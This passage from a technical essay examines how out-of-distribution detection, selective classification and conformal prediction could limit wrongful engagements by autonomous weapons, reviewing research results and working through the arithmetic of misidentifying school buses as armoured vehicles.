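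Unfamiliar objects cause a different error, which even perfect training on the known classes would not remove. Suppose that of all the objects that produce a certain image, 49.8 percent are tanks, 0.1 percent are troop carriers, 0.1 percent are trucks and 50 percent are combine harvesters. The training set contains no harvesters, so a classifier that has learned it perfectly outputs 0.996 for tank and 0.002 each for troop carrier and truck. It would output the same numbers if harvesters never produced that image. A weapon that attacks on the basis of this output will hit a harvester half the time.

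Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that in some situations of this kind no confidence threshold matches the best possible rule. They also derive that rule, which combines the classifier's confidence with a comparison of how common the image is among unfamiliar and familiar objects. It can be rewritten in terms of B and C if one assumes that unfamiliar objects are never valid targets. Let q be the probability of a valid target given that the object is of a familiar kind, and let ρ be the odds, given the image, that it is unfamiliar. Then

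p = q / (1 + ρ)

With C = 99B and a flawless classifier (q = 1), the weapon may attack only if ρ is below 1/99. With q = 0.996, ρ must be below about 1/165.

To compute ρ, developers would need to know how common unfamiliar objects are and how often they produce such an image. Narasimhan and colleagues concede that developers can hardly expect to have this data. Energy, Mahalanobis distance and the other OOD scores are substitutes for ρ, but none is measured in odds, so developers can't tell from a score whether ρ is 1/50 or 1/500.

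### Coverage and selective risk

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a threshold for its results on test data. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the two quantities involved. Let g(x) be 1 if the system acts on input x and 0 if it abstains. Then

coverage = average of g(x)

selective risk = average of [error(x) × g(x)] / coverage

where error(x) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Each threshold gives one pair of values, and together the pairs form the risk-coverage curve. The paper describes how to pick a point on it: set a maximum risk, then look for the rule with the highest coverage that stays below it with a chosen level of confidence.

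The better the score ranks inputs, the better the curve can be. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal that ranks every correct answer above every mistake. If a classifier is right 90 percent of the time, the ideal version could act on 90 percent of inputs without error. At 95 percent coverage, 5.3 percent of its answers would be wrong.

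Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between real and ideal performance into several sources, including ambiguous inputs, a classifier too simple for the task, badly ordered scores, small test sets and distribution shift. Their most useful result for weapon design is that the usual recalibration methods leave the order of the inputs almost unchanged. Recalibration can correct a stated confidence of 0.99 to a true 0.93, which the reject rule needs, but if a particular bus scored above a particular tank beforehand, it will nearly always do so afterwards. Any threshold that lets the weapon attack the tank will then also let it attack the bus. In their experiments, averaging five networks, which does reorder inputs, narrowed the gap the most, while distribution shift widened it.

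Their analysis counts all errors equally, and they leave the case where some errors are more serious than others for later work. For a weapon, some errors do far more harm than others. Calling an enemy tank a troop carrier may not matter at all, while calling a bus a troop carrier could kill everyone on board.

### The school buses

Trumbull's hypothetical weapon from the Lieber Institute article recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles and has a 10 percent error rate on school buses. If it encounters 20 armoured vehicles and 200 buses, on average it correctly engages 19.8 armoured vehicles and wrongly engages 20 buses.

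Adding a check that refuses 80 percent of the mistaken buses, but also 20 percent of the recognised vehicles, leaves the weapon with 15.8 right engagements and 4 wrongful ones. The two refusal rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate a fairly good check. The table also shows the results if the check refuses more of the buses and the same 20 percent of the vehicles.

| Share of mistaken buses refused | Right engagements | Wrongful engagements | Wrongful share of attacks | Net value if C = 99B |
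|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 19.8 | 20 | 50.3% | −1,960B |
| 80% | 15.8 | 4 | 20.2% | −380B |
| 95% | 15.8 | 1 | 5.9% | −83B |
| 99.2% | 15.8 | 0.16 | 1.0% | 0 |

The first check halves the number of attacks and removes four fifths of the wrongful ones, yet one attack in five still hits a bus. The check would have to reject 99.2 percent of the buses mistaken for targets to bring that down to one in a hundred. Even then, a force for which C = 99B would gain nothing by launching the weapon, because an average attack would have a 0.99 probability of being right, which is the break-even point.

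The required performance also depends on the mix of objects. With 20 buses instead of 200, refusing 92 percent of the misidentified ones would be enough, but with 2,000 it would take 99.92 percent.

Researchers usually report the quality of an OOD score as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If the scores of mistaken buses and recognised vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, the 80 percent check corresponds to an AUROC of about 88 percent and the 99.2 percent check to about 99 percent. Real scores rarely follow such curves, and this conversion depends heavily on their tails, so it is only a rough guide to reading published figures.

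The calculation assumes that the weapon encounters each object once, that it attacks every object it recognises as a target and the check accepts, and that the rates measured in testing hold in the field. It also assumes that every armoured vehicle is a lawful target with no civilians nearby, and that buses are the only civilian objects the weapon confuses with armour. Each assumption probably makes the weapon look better than it would be in practice.

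The 80 percent is the share of refusals among the 20 buses that the classifier mistakes for armoured vehicles, not among all buses. These 20 look most like armoured vehicles to the classifier, so a check that refuses 80 percent of all buses may do much worse on them, especially if it uses the classifier's own features. Developers should therefore measure the check on the classifier's mistakes, and they need to collect many of them to do so.

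The figures are also averages. If the classifier fails on one model of bus and the local school authority owns 200 of that model, the weapon could misidentify nearly all of them.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's outputs into a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes the procedure.

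1. Developers set aside n labelled images that the network did not train on. They give each a score that is high when the classifier did badly on it, such as one minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. Here α is the error rate they will tolerate.
3. For a new image, they work out the score each label would have if it were correct, and keep every label at or below the cutoff.

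With 999 images and α = 0.01, the cutoff is the 990th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A weapon could attack only when every label in the set is military, and abstain when the set is empty or contains both "tank" and "bus".

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 99 percent of the time if the new image comes from the same source as the 999. In that case, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1 percent chance of being in the top ten. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a bad one will produce large sets, and the weapon will seldom attack. With fewer than 99 images and α = 0.01, the position in step 2 is greater than n, so the set contains every label and the weapon abstains.

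The images, including the new one, must be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This holds for independent draws from one fixed distribution, but not when the earlier images come from a test range in June and the new one comes from a battlefield in January.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes as marginal. If buses make up 1 percent of the inputs, the sets could omit "bus" for every bus and still be right 99 percent of the time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that exact guarantees for each individual case are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. Developers can get a guarantee for buses by calibrating on them separately, but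 they can do this only for kinds of object they have thought to collect.

The guarantee also limits the error rate across all inputs, whereas a commander cares about the error rate among the objects the weapon attacks. If the weapon attacks 5 percent of the objects it examines, and all the errors fall among those, a 1 percent overall error rate means that 20 percent of attacks are errors. The correct label for a harvester isn't on the list, so no prediction set can contain it.

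### Repairs for a changed distribution

Conformal methods can be adapted to some kinds of shift, given further assumptions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a weighted version for covariate shift. Each calibration image gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x in the field / probability of x in the calibration data

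and developers take the cutoff from the weighted scores. This restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the relation between images and labels has not changed.

Suppose snow appears in 1 percent of 1,000 calibration images but in 50 percent of images in the field. Each of the ten snowy images then gets a weight of 50, and the others get about 0.5. By a standard approximation, the weighted set is as informative as roughly 40 equally weighted images. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that the loss of precision need not be as large as the biggest weight suggests, which makes the method more practical. But if snow, or a kind of vehicle, appears in the field and never in the calibration images, its weight is infinite and there are no images to apply it to.

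Another approach assumes a limit on how far the distribution will move. The method in *When Environments Shift* (2026) raises the cutoff enough to keep the guarantee for every distribution within a distance r of the original. Somebody has to choose r before deployment, and they cannot calculate from the old data whether the battlefield's distribution will be within that distance.

Another option is to keep the method unchanged and calculate how much of the guarantee remains. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper on optimisation software, proves a simple bound. If the total-variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event) is at most ρ′, the guarantee falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − ρ′. Suppose a tenth of the objects in the field are of kinds absent from the calibration data, and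 the rest are distributed as before. The distance is then 0.10, and the guarantee falls from 99 to 89 percent, which allows for an error on every new object.

Unlabelled images from the field can help restore coverage. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the classifier's own guesses as labels for such images. In tests on digits and small photographs, this recovered some of the lost coverage but made the label sets larger, so a weapon using the method would abstain more. The theory assumes a limit on how much the appearance of each class changes.

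*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes online methods as aiming to maintain coverage while the distribution changes. These methods adjust the cutoff after each prediction, depending on whether it was right. That suits weather forecasting, where the outcome is known the next day. A munition that destroys itself in the attack gets no such feedback, and a fleet would have to adjust its cutoff based on its wrongful engagements.

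### Why unfamiliarity is not learnable in general

All these repairs fail for objects unlike anything in the data, unless somebody can bound the change in advance. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no algorithm can learn to recognise every unfamiliar object from familiar examples alone without restrictions on what it may encounter. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best rule available to it as the number of familiar examples grows. The same rate must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

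The reason is easiest to see when familiar and unfamiliar objects can look the same. Two regions might have identical enemy tanks, but many harvesters in the first look just like tanks through a heat camera, while none in the second do. The training images of tanks are the same for both regions, so the algorithm produces the same check for both. But the best check for the first region may reject images that the best check for the second accepts, and a single check can't be close to the best in both.

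Fang and colleagues show that the problem can persist even if no unfamiliar object looks exactly like a familiar one. Their theorem applies to families of rules that have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a family can label points, and no limit on how many different inputs their rules can accept. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, which is enough for learning ordinary classification but not for learning to detect unfamiliar objects, because any finite training set leaves gaps between its images and an unfamiliar object may fall into any of them.

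Several restrictions make detection learnable again. One requires a finite number of possible inputs and a family of rules rich enough to pick out almost any subset of them. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are about 10 to the power of 9,864 possible 64-by-64 images with 256 grey levels. In the worst case, a learner would have to memorise which of them are familiar, so this result has little practical value.

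For a limited set of possible familiar distributions, Fang and colleagues describe a more realistic condition called compatibility. It requires one rule to be nearly the best possible both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere, and that different settings need different designs.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They use a weaker definition of learnability, in which the number of examples needed can vary between distributions without an overall limit. Even under this definition, it is not enough for familiar and unfamiliar inputs to be disjoint, but detection becomes learnable if a gap of at least some known distance τ separates them. The check can then accept an input only if it lies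 within τ of a training image. It will never accept an unfamiliar object, and it will wrongly refuse fewer familiar ones as training images accumulate. This is the nearest-neighbour method with k = 1, and the theorem gives a condition under which it should work. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable for disjoint inputs if the probability density of either group changes smoothly enough.

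They suggest that OOD detectors do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a wide gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. That seems plausible, and it is a reason for caution with weapons, because the gap is least certain for the objects that a weapon is most likely to attack by mistake. An aeroplane may be far from a tank in feature space, but a bus can be close to a troop carrier when seen from above, and an enemy can narrow the gap with camouflage or decoys.

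Data from the place of deployment offers another way around the impossibility result. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, extend that result to systems that must reject both unfamiliar objects and likely misclassifications. They call it futile to seek an efficient learning algorithm that uses only familiar data and assumes nothing about the distribution. Their method adds an unlabelled recording of what the system encounters in use, and learns how this mixture of familiar and unfamiliar objects differs from the training data. A force could collect such a recording by flying the same sensor over the area before it launches any weapons, but the recording would miss whatever arrived later.

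A related theory, PQ learning, also uses unlabelled data from the new setting. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) credits it with showing that abstention gets around the difficulty of arbitrary shift. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems, which concern learners that see only familiar data and must be both safe and useful. Safety alone is trivial, since a weapon that never fires makes no wrongful engagements. PQ learning guarantees few refusals only on inputs like the training data, so the system may refuse a very large share of inputs from the new setting. *Learning When to Stop* also mentions a variant that can reject the entire new setting. For a weapon, that would mean examining a recording from the area and deciding not to launch.

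### How many trials a claim needs

Without a theorem to rely on, developers have to test. Suppose they want to claim that a weapon attacks fewer than one in a thousand of the buses it encounters. If the true rate were exactly 0.1 percent, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. To make the claim with 95 percent confidence, n must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

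0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The weapon must therefore let 2,995 buses pass without attacking any of them. A test that allows one attack needs about 4,740 buses. A weapon that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail the zero-attack test. One with a true rate of 0.05 percent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has about a 74 percent chance.

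A rate of 0.1 percent is still slightly too high for the example above. With 200 buses, it would produce an average of 0.2 wrongful engagements and 15.8 correct ones, so 1.2 percent of attacks would be wrongful. Reducing that share to 1 percent requires a rate of 0.08 percent per bus, and demonstrating that rate would take about 3,740 buses without a failure.

The trials have to be independent, so 3,000 video frames of ten buses count for little more than ten trials.

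The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. If terrain, season, time of day, sensor and altitude can each take three values, there are 243 combinations, and proving the claim separately for each would take about 728,000 trials. Developers can pool combinations if they assume the error rate is similar across them. They can also run the trials in simulation, but they need separate evidence to extend the claim from simulated buses to real ones. Every update to the network's weights also puts the old results in doubt, because the new version may fail on different buses.

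## Experiments on ordinary photographs

Researchers develop and test most OOD detectors on civilian photographs, which are cheap and plentiful. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of very small pictures, such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks, or ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and 1.2 million training images. CIFAR-100, a collection related to CIFAR-10, has a hundred classes. In a typical test, researchers train a classifier on one collection, run it on images from that collection and from others, and measure how well the detector's score separates the two groups.

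### Confidence when images get worse

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether a network's confidence still matches its accuracy when image quality drops. They trained networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then degraded the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. The correct labels stayed the same, so this was covariate shift. They compared plain softmax confidence with several alternatives, including temperature scaling fitted to clean images, Monte Carlo dropout, and ensembles of ten networks.

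One of their measures was the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₛ (nₛ / N) × |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|

where nₛ is the number of predictions in group s and N is the total. If a network is 90 percent confident about each of 1,000 images and right about 800 of them, its calibration error is 0.10.

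Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method tested as the damage increased. The table gives calibration errors for ImageNet across all the kinds and levels of damage.

| Method | Median error | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and lightly damaged images, but much of its benefit disappeared as the damage grew. On one online-advertising dataset, it made the predicted probabilities worse than no scaling. A developer who calibrates a weapon on clear images from a test range therefore has little reason to trust the weapon's confidence scores when there is smoke.

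Ensembles performed best on damaged photographs. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one, which matters when the processor is small. Under heavy damage, single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the advantage of ensembles doesn't seem to come from their extra capacity.

Even the ensemble's error of 0.032 is large when applied to the reject rule. With C = 99B, overstating the probability of a valid target by 3.2 points would turn an attack that appears to break even into an expected loss of 3.2B. The error is also an average over all confidence levels, and it could be larger or smaller near 0.99, the threshold for attacking.

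In the same study, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten kinds of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included sixty other kinds. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65 percent of the answers they gave with a confidence of at least 0.90 were right. Every answer about a sequence from an unknown kind counts as wrong, so this figure depends on how many such sequences the mixture contains.

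### Far and near objects

Many researchers use OpenOOD, a shared set of tests and software, to evaluate how well methods detect objects outside the trained classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods with it. The paper divides unfamiliar images into far ones, which differ plainly from the training images, and near ones, which resemble them. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and textures are far, while objects from CIFAR-100, such as bottles and apples, are near.

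The table gives the AUROC in percent for some of the methods. Random guessing would score 50. ASH, the only method not described earlier, removes or simplifies much of the network's internal activity before computing the score.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
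| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

On ImageNet, these methods score 9 to 19 points higher on far images than on near ones. Part of that gap arises because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how difficult they were for detectors. On CIFAR-10, where they sorted the test sets by content, the gap is only 2 to 6 points. Near images do seem harder to detect, but the ImageNet figures alone can't show how much harder.

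The ranking of the methods also changes between collections. ASH is the best of these six on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, while the Mahalanobis distance falls from 84.2 to little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every collection. A weapon developer therefore can't assume that a method that ranks high in a published comparison will also do well on images from the weapon's sensor.

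Changes to training helped in some cases. On ImageNet, the best result on near images, 82.2 percent, came from combining ASH with a network trained on randomly altered images. On CIFAR-100, training on sample outliers gave the best result on near images, 88.3 percent, but the outliers resembled one of the near test sets. Several methods that used no outliers did better on far images.

AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds. For a single threshold, researchers often report FPR95, which is usually the share of unfamiliar images that a check accepts when it accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. Some papers reverse the two groups. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, treat unfamiliar images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images that a check refuses when it refuses 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable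 only if the papers use the same definition.

Newer detectors often build on vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can compare a picture with a written description. A common approach compares each image with the names of the known classes and with "negative" texts that describe other things. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector of this kind. With ImageNet as the familiar collection, the detector had an AUROC of 96.7 percent and an FPR95 of 18.2 percent on a far set of textures. On NINCO, a near set, its AUROC was 84.2 percent and its FPR95 was 60.9 percent. Under the usual definition of FPR95, the detector would accept about six in ten of the near objects as familiar. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection, it separated handwritten digits almost perfectly, but its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 60.1 percent.

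Progress on near images looks slow elsewhere too. *RankOOD* (2025) claims the best result on near images for a smaller version of ImageNet, with an AUROC half a point above the strongest rival and an FPR95 lower by 4.3 percent. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a method that led on far images after training on only 50,000 ImageNet pictures, but notes that methods trained on the full collection are typically stronger on near images.

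Most of the test objects probably appeared in a vision-language model's original training data, so they are new only in that they are missing from the list of permitted answers. These tests may therefore measure little about how the model handles objects that are new to it. The earlier exposure could be an advantage for a weapon, since a model trained on many pictures of combine harvesters is more likely to recognise one, but this depends on the weapon's images resembling the training pictures.

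### Known objects under new conditions

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that research on OOD detection tests only on new classes, although classifiers also fail on known classes under new conditions. They consider it misleading to call new classes "near", because a known object in a new setting is nearer still. The objection is serious for a weapon, because a force will meet snow, dust and unusual viewing angles more often than an entirely new kind of vehicle.

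OpenOOD v1.5 partly addresses this with a test that Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection. They add new images of the known classes (damaged photographs, pictures in other styles and newly collected photographs), which the detector must accept while still rejecting new classes. On ImageNet, most methods lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. Maximum softmax fell from 76.0 to 60.8 percent, and the best combination of training method and score reached only 69.7 percent.

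The detectors evidently reacted to the change in conditions as well as to new objects. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is undesirable because a person would still call a blurred dog a dog, and because a system that rejects such images loses correct answers its classifier would have given.

It is also not clear that a detector should accept every known object. In the full-spectrum test, the ordinary classifier labelled only 54 percent of the familiar images correctly, compared with 76 percent in the standard test. Refusing an image that the classifier got wrong would have prevented a mistake, but the scoring penalises the detector for it, because a test of novelty does not measure whether the classifier is right.

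### Detecting novelty and predicting error

Jaeger and colleagues therefore propose testing whether a score predicts the classifier's mistakes. In their example, a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears is given an image of a breed of ape missing from its training data. Researchers could argue over whether this image is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier labels it correctly. And if the classifier mislabels an ordinary bear, the usual OOD test still counts the detector as correct for accepting that image.

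Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages selective risk (the error rate among accepted inputs) over all thresholds. It penalises a poor classifier as well as a poor confidence score. They used it to compare methods from several research fields on tissue slides, wildlife-camera pictures, damaged photographs and new classes. Plain softmax confidence, the baseline that many of the other methods were meant to replace, performed best overall.

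This suggests that methods which improve the detection of new classes can do worse at detecting other kinds of failure, so a developer who replaces the confidence threshold with an OOD score could make the weapon worse. Softmax confidence still isn't safe, and using both, as in the design described at the start, seems wiser. An average over all thresholds may also be the wrong summary for a weapon, which would operate where selective risk is very low. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that some uses require measurements at particular levels of coverage.

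Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more fundamentally in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, where they argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool for finding unfamiliar ones. Logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and feature-based scores measure whether the network's internal description of the image is unusual, but an unfamiliar object can pass either check.

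In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown pictures of dogs. The training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7 percent. This is worrying because a weapon trained to recognise tanks, troop carriers and trucks could similarly fail to flag an unfamiliar object that resembles one of them.

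Li and colleagues estimated how much of the failure comes from the features and how much from the score. They trained a simple detector on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a developer can't do for objects nobody has foreseen. The detector's remaining error approximates the minimum for any score based on those features. Even for the largest network they tested, this error was over 5 percent on a set of new classes resembling ImageNet's. Existing scores did considerably worse than the detector, partly because they also used features irrelevant to the particular objects. The useful features differed between test sets, so choosing features that helped with one kind of unfamiliar object could hurt with another.

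Logit-based scores were no more reliable, with an average FPR95 (as usually defined) above 60 percent across 14 ImageNet classifiers. They also wrongly suggested that familiar photographs containing several objects were unfamiliar, because more than one label fitted. The AUROC for separating those photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 60 percent. A weapon's camera could easily produce such pictures, for example of a tank beside a truck.

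Li and colleagues also tested common remedies:

- Training on sample outliers improved the detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by more than 10 percent.
- An added "none of these" class worked when the new objects resembled the examples. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of other things. It could reject bottles and cans, but it did badly on hamsters and mice.
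- Bayesian uncertainty became less useful as the training set grew, because more data left less doubt about the network's weights. The demonstration used a Bayesian version of only the last layer, with three classes. It doesn't contradict the finding that ensembles stay better calibrated on damaged images, which is a different task.

An indirect measure may still be useful. Several scores are good at separating out images that are very unlike the training data, and Li and colleagues accept that the methods sometimes work reasonably well. Better features also help. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, a network trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier in every detection test they ran. Li and colleagues agree that larger models and more data help, but found that detection of objects similar to the training classes improved extremely slowly.

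Researchers can also train a detector more directly to tell unknown objects from known ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) paste foreign objects into street scenes and train a small network to tell the pasted pixels from the original ones. Because pasted objects only approximate real unknown ones, the network also estimates how much evidence supports each decision. Across five sets of driving scenes, the method had an average false positive rate of 2.5 percent and an average precision of 90.9 percent. These figures are much better than those for near objects on ImageNet, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

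Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic, in many uses, to find examples that represent what the system will later encounter. The driving results show that pasted objects can represent real obstacles well enough on those roads, but a harvester among tanks may be harder to distinguish than an object lying on tarmac. It seems right to object that no score from an ordinary classifier can reliably catch every kind of novelty. An imperfect check could still reduce harm, provided nobody treats a low OOD score as proof that an object is familiar.

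### Who benefits from abstention

Abstention can reduce errors on average but barely reduce them for some groups of inputs. Suppose a classifier labels 900 vehicles of a common style and 100 of a regional style that was rare in its training data. It is correct on 90 percent of the common vehicles and 60 percent of the regional ones. It assigns high confidence to many of its mistakes on the regional vehicles, so a confidence threshold removes few of them. The counts below are hypothetical.

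| | Common style | Regional style | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without abstention | 90 of 900 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |
| Wrong answers with abstention | 27 of 756 (3.6%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 57 of 816 (7%) |

The threshold cuts the overall error rate by almost half. Among regional vehicles, however, the error rate rises from 40 percent of all answers to 50 percent of accepted ones, because the threshold removes half of the right answers but only a quarter of the wrong ones.

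Abstention still reduces the number of mistakes in both groups, since refusing to act can't create a wrong answer. With the same number of launches, the owners of regional vehicles would be somewhat safer. But if a commander launches twice as many weapons because the overall error rate is lower, the number of mistakes about regional vehicles rises from 40 to 60, while the number for common vehicles falls from 90 to 54. Developers can find this pattern only if they know which groups to examine and report selective risk separately for each.

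### Objects the detector overlooks

In the tests on CIFAR and ImageNet, the classifier labels each picture as a whole, so the tests leave out the detection stage. An object detector discards any box below a confidence threshold, and an OOD check that runs on the remaining boxes can't flag an object that none of them covers.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found two flaws in the standard benchmark for this task. Its metrics, AUROC and FPR95, use only the boxes a detector produces, so the scores left out the 59 percent of images in one test set where a detector produced no box above the threshold. The benchmark was also meant to exclude objects from the known classes, but many of its images included people or dining tables, both known classes.

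Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images by hand and built a new benchmark of 7,767 images with labelled unknown objects. For detectors trained on everyday classes such as dogs, horses and couches, near objects included foxes, zebras and beds. For the "farther" sets, they took detectors trained on driving scenes and tested them on unrelated photographs. They combined three families of detectors with OOD scores adapted from image classification.

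The combined systems correctly identified only about 14 percent of the "near" unknown objects, those most similar to the known classes. In the farther sets, they identified about 3 percent using scores based on the network's output and 9 percent using scores based on its internal features. Unknown objects were therefore harder to find when they were less similar to the known classes, the reverse of the usual result in classification. The more similar objects were also more likely to be mistaken for a known class.

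The danger of overlooking an object depends on the machine. A self-driving car may hit an object that its detector misses, whereas a weapon won't aim at a harvester that its detector misses. For choosing a target, the more dangerous case is a near object that the detector boxes and labels wrongly. But a missed object still matters when the weapon attacks something beside it, such as a tank next to an unusual civilian vehicle.

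Montoya and colleagues recommend using the older measures alongside their own, because their own depend on complete labels. Photographs often contain unknown objects that nobody has labelled, and a system that correctly finds one gets no credit. They also note that the results depend on the detector's threshold. Lowering it would give the OOD check more boxes to examine, but would probably also produce more false alarms.

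The pixel-level method of Hölle and colleagues scores every pixel, so it discards no boxes and could in principle mark an unknown vehicle that an object detector has missed. Even a low error rate can be a problem, though, because wrongly flagging 2.5 percent of the familiar pixels in a one-megapixel frame would mark about 25,000 pixels, far more than a distant vehicle occupies. The system would still need a rule for deciding which flagged patches are objects and which should stop an attack.

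### From photographs to a battlefield

The earlier school-bus example can show what the benchmark figures would mean if they carried over. Suppose, as before, that a check refuses 20 percent of the recognised vehicles and that its scores follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 82.2 percent, the best near result on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, it would refuse about 68 percent of the 20 mistaken buses. The weapon would make 15.8 right engagements and about 6.4 wrongful ones, so 29 percent of its attacks would hit buses. With the same combination of methods' far AUROC of 96.1 percent, the check would refuse 95 percent of the mistaken buses, but about 6 percent of attacks would still be wrongful.

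The figure for near-out-of-distribution images seems the better guide, since the classifier has already mistaken these buses for military vehicles. Even that figure may be too optimistic, because the benchmarks average over all unfamiliar images.

A military system could also do better than these figures, because it may have only a few classes to learn, and most detectors scored higher on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 than on the thousand of ImageNet. But the experiment with cats and dogs suggests that a network with few classes may never learn the features it needs to detect something new. Which effect is larger will depend on the sensor and the vehicles, so researchers have to test this on images of those vehicles from that sensor.

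Tuning also makes it harder to carry results over to other domains. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most methods on natural-image collections such as CIFAR and ImageNet, so it searches for new settings on each benchmark in its own comparisons. The search uses validation sets of familiar and unfamiliar images where the method needs them. This is fair to the methods, but the published scores then depend on having suitable unfamiliar examples in advance. A force can collect images of civilian vehicles for tuning, but not of a decoy that an enemy introduces afterwards.

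The review by Hodge and colleagues describes the safety case that engineers would need in addition to a benchmark score. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. To build one, engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what each component must do to prevent them. For a weapon, this would produce a requirement such as a maximum rate of wrongful engagements in a certain region, with the OOD check responsible for part of it. Independent testers then look for the system's limits before deployment, using data that the developers did not train on.

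A civilian benchmark can help developers choose which methods to try, and it can expose a weakness with little effort. If a detector accepts most unfamiliar objects that resemble the ones it was trained on, even in clear photographs with no enemy trying to deceive it, its makers need specific evidence before claiming that it will work in combat. A high score provides much less support for a safety case, because the photographs come from neither the weapon's sensor nor its operating environment.

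The safety case must also remain valid after deployment. Hodge and colleagues say that engineers should monitor whether their assumptions still hold, record violations, and decide beforehand how the system will respond to an alert. OOD detection can help with this monitoring as well as with individual decisions. A fleet that suddenly refuses many more objects than it did in testing may have entered conditions its developers did not anticipate, and the commander could stop further launches while people examine the refused images. This requires each weapon to send back its images before it is destroyed.

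## Experiments on military imagery

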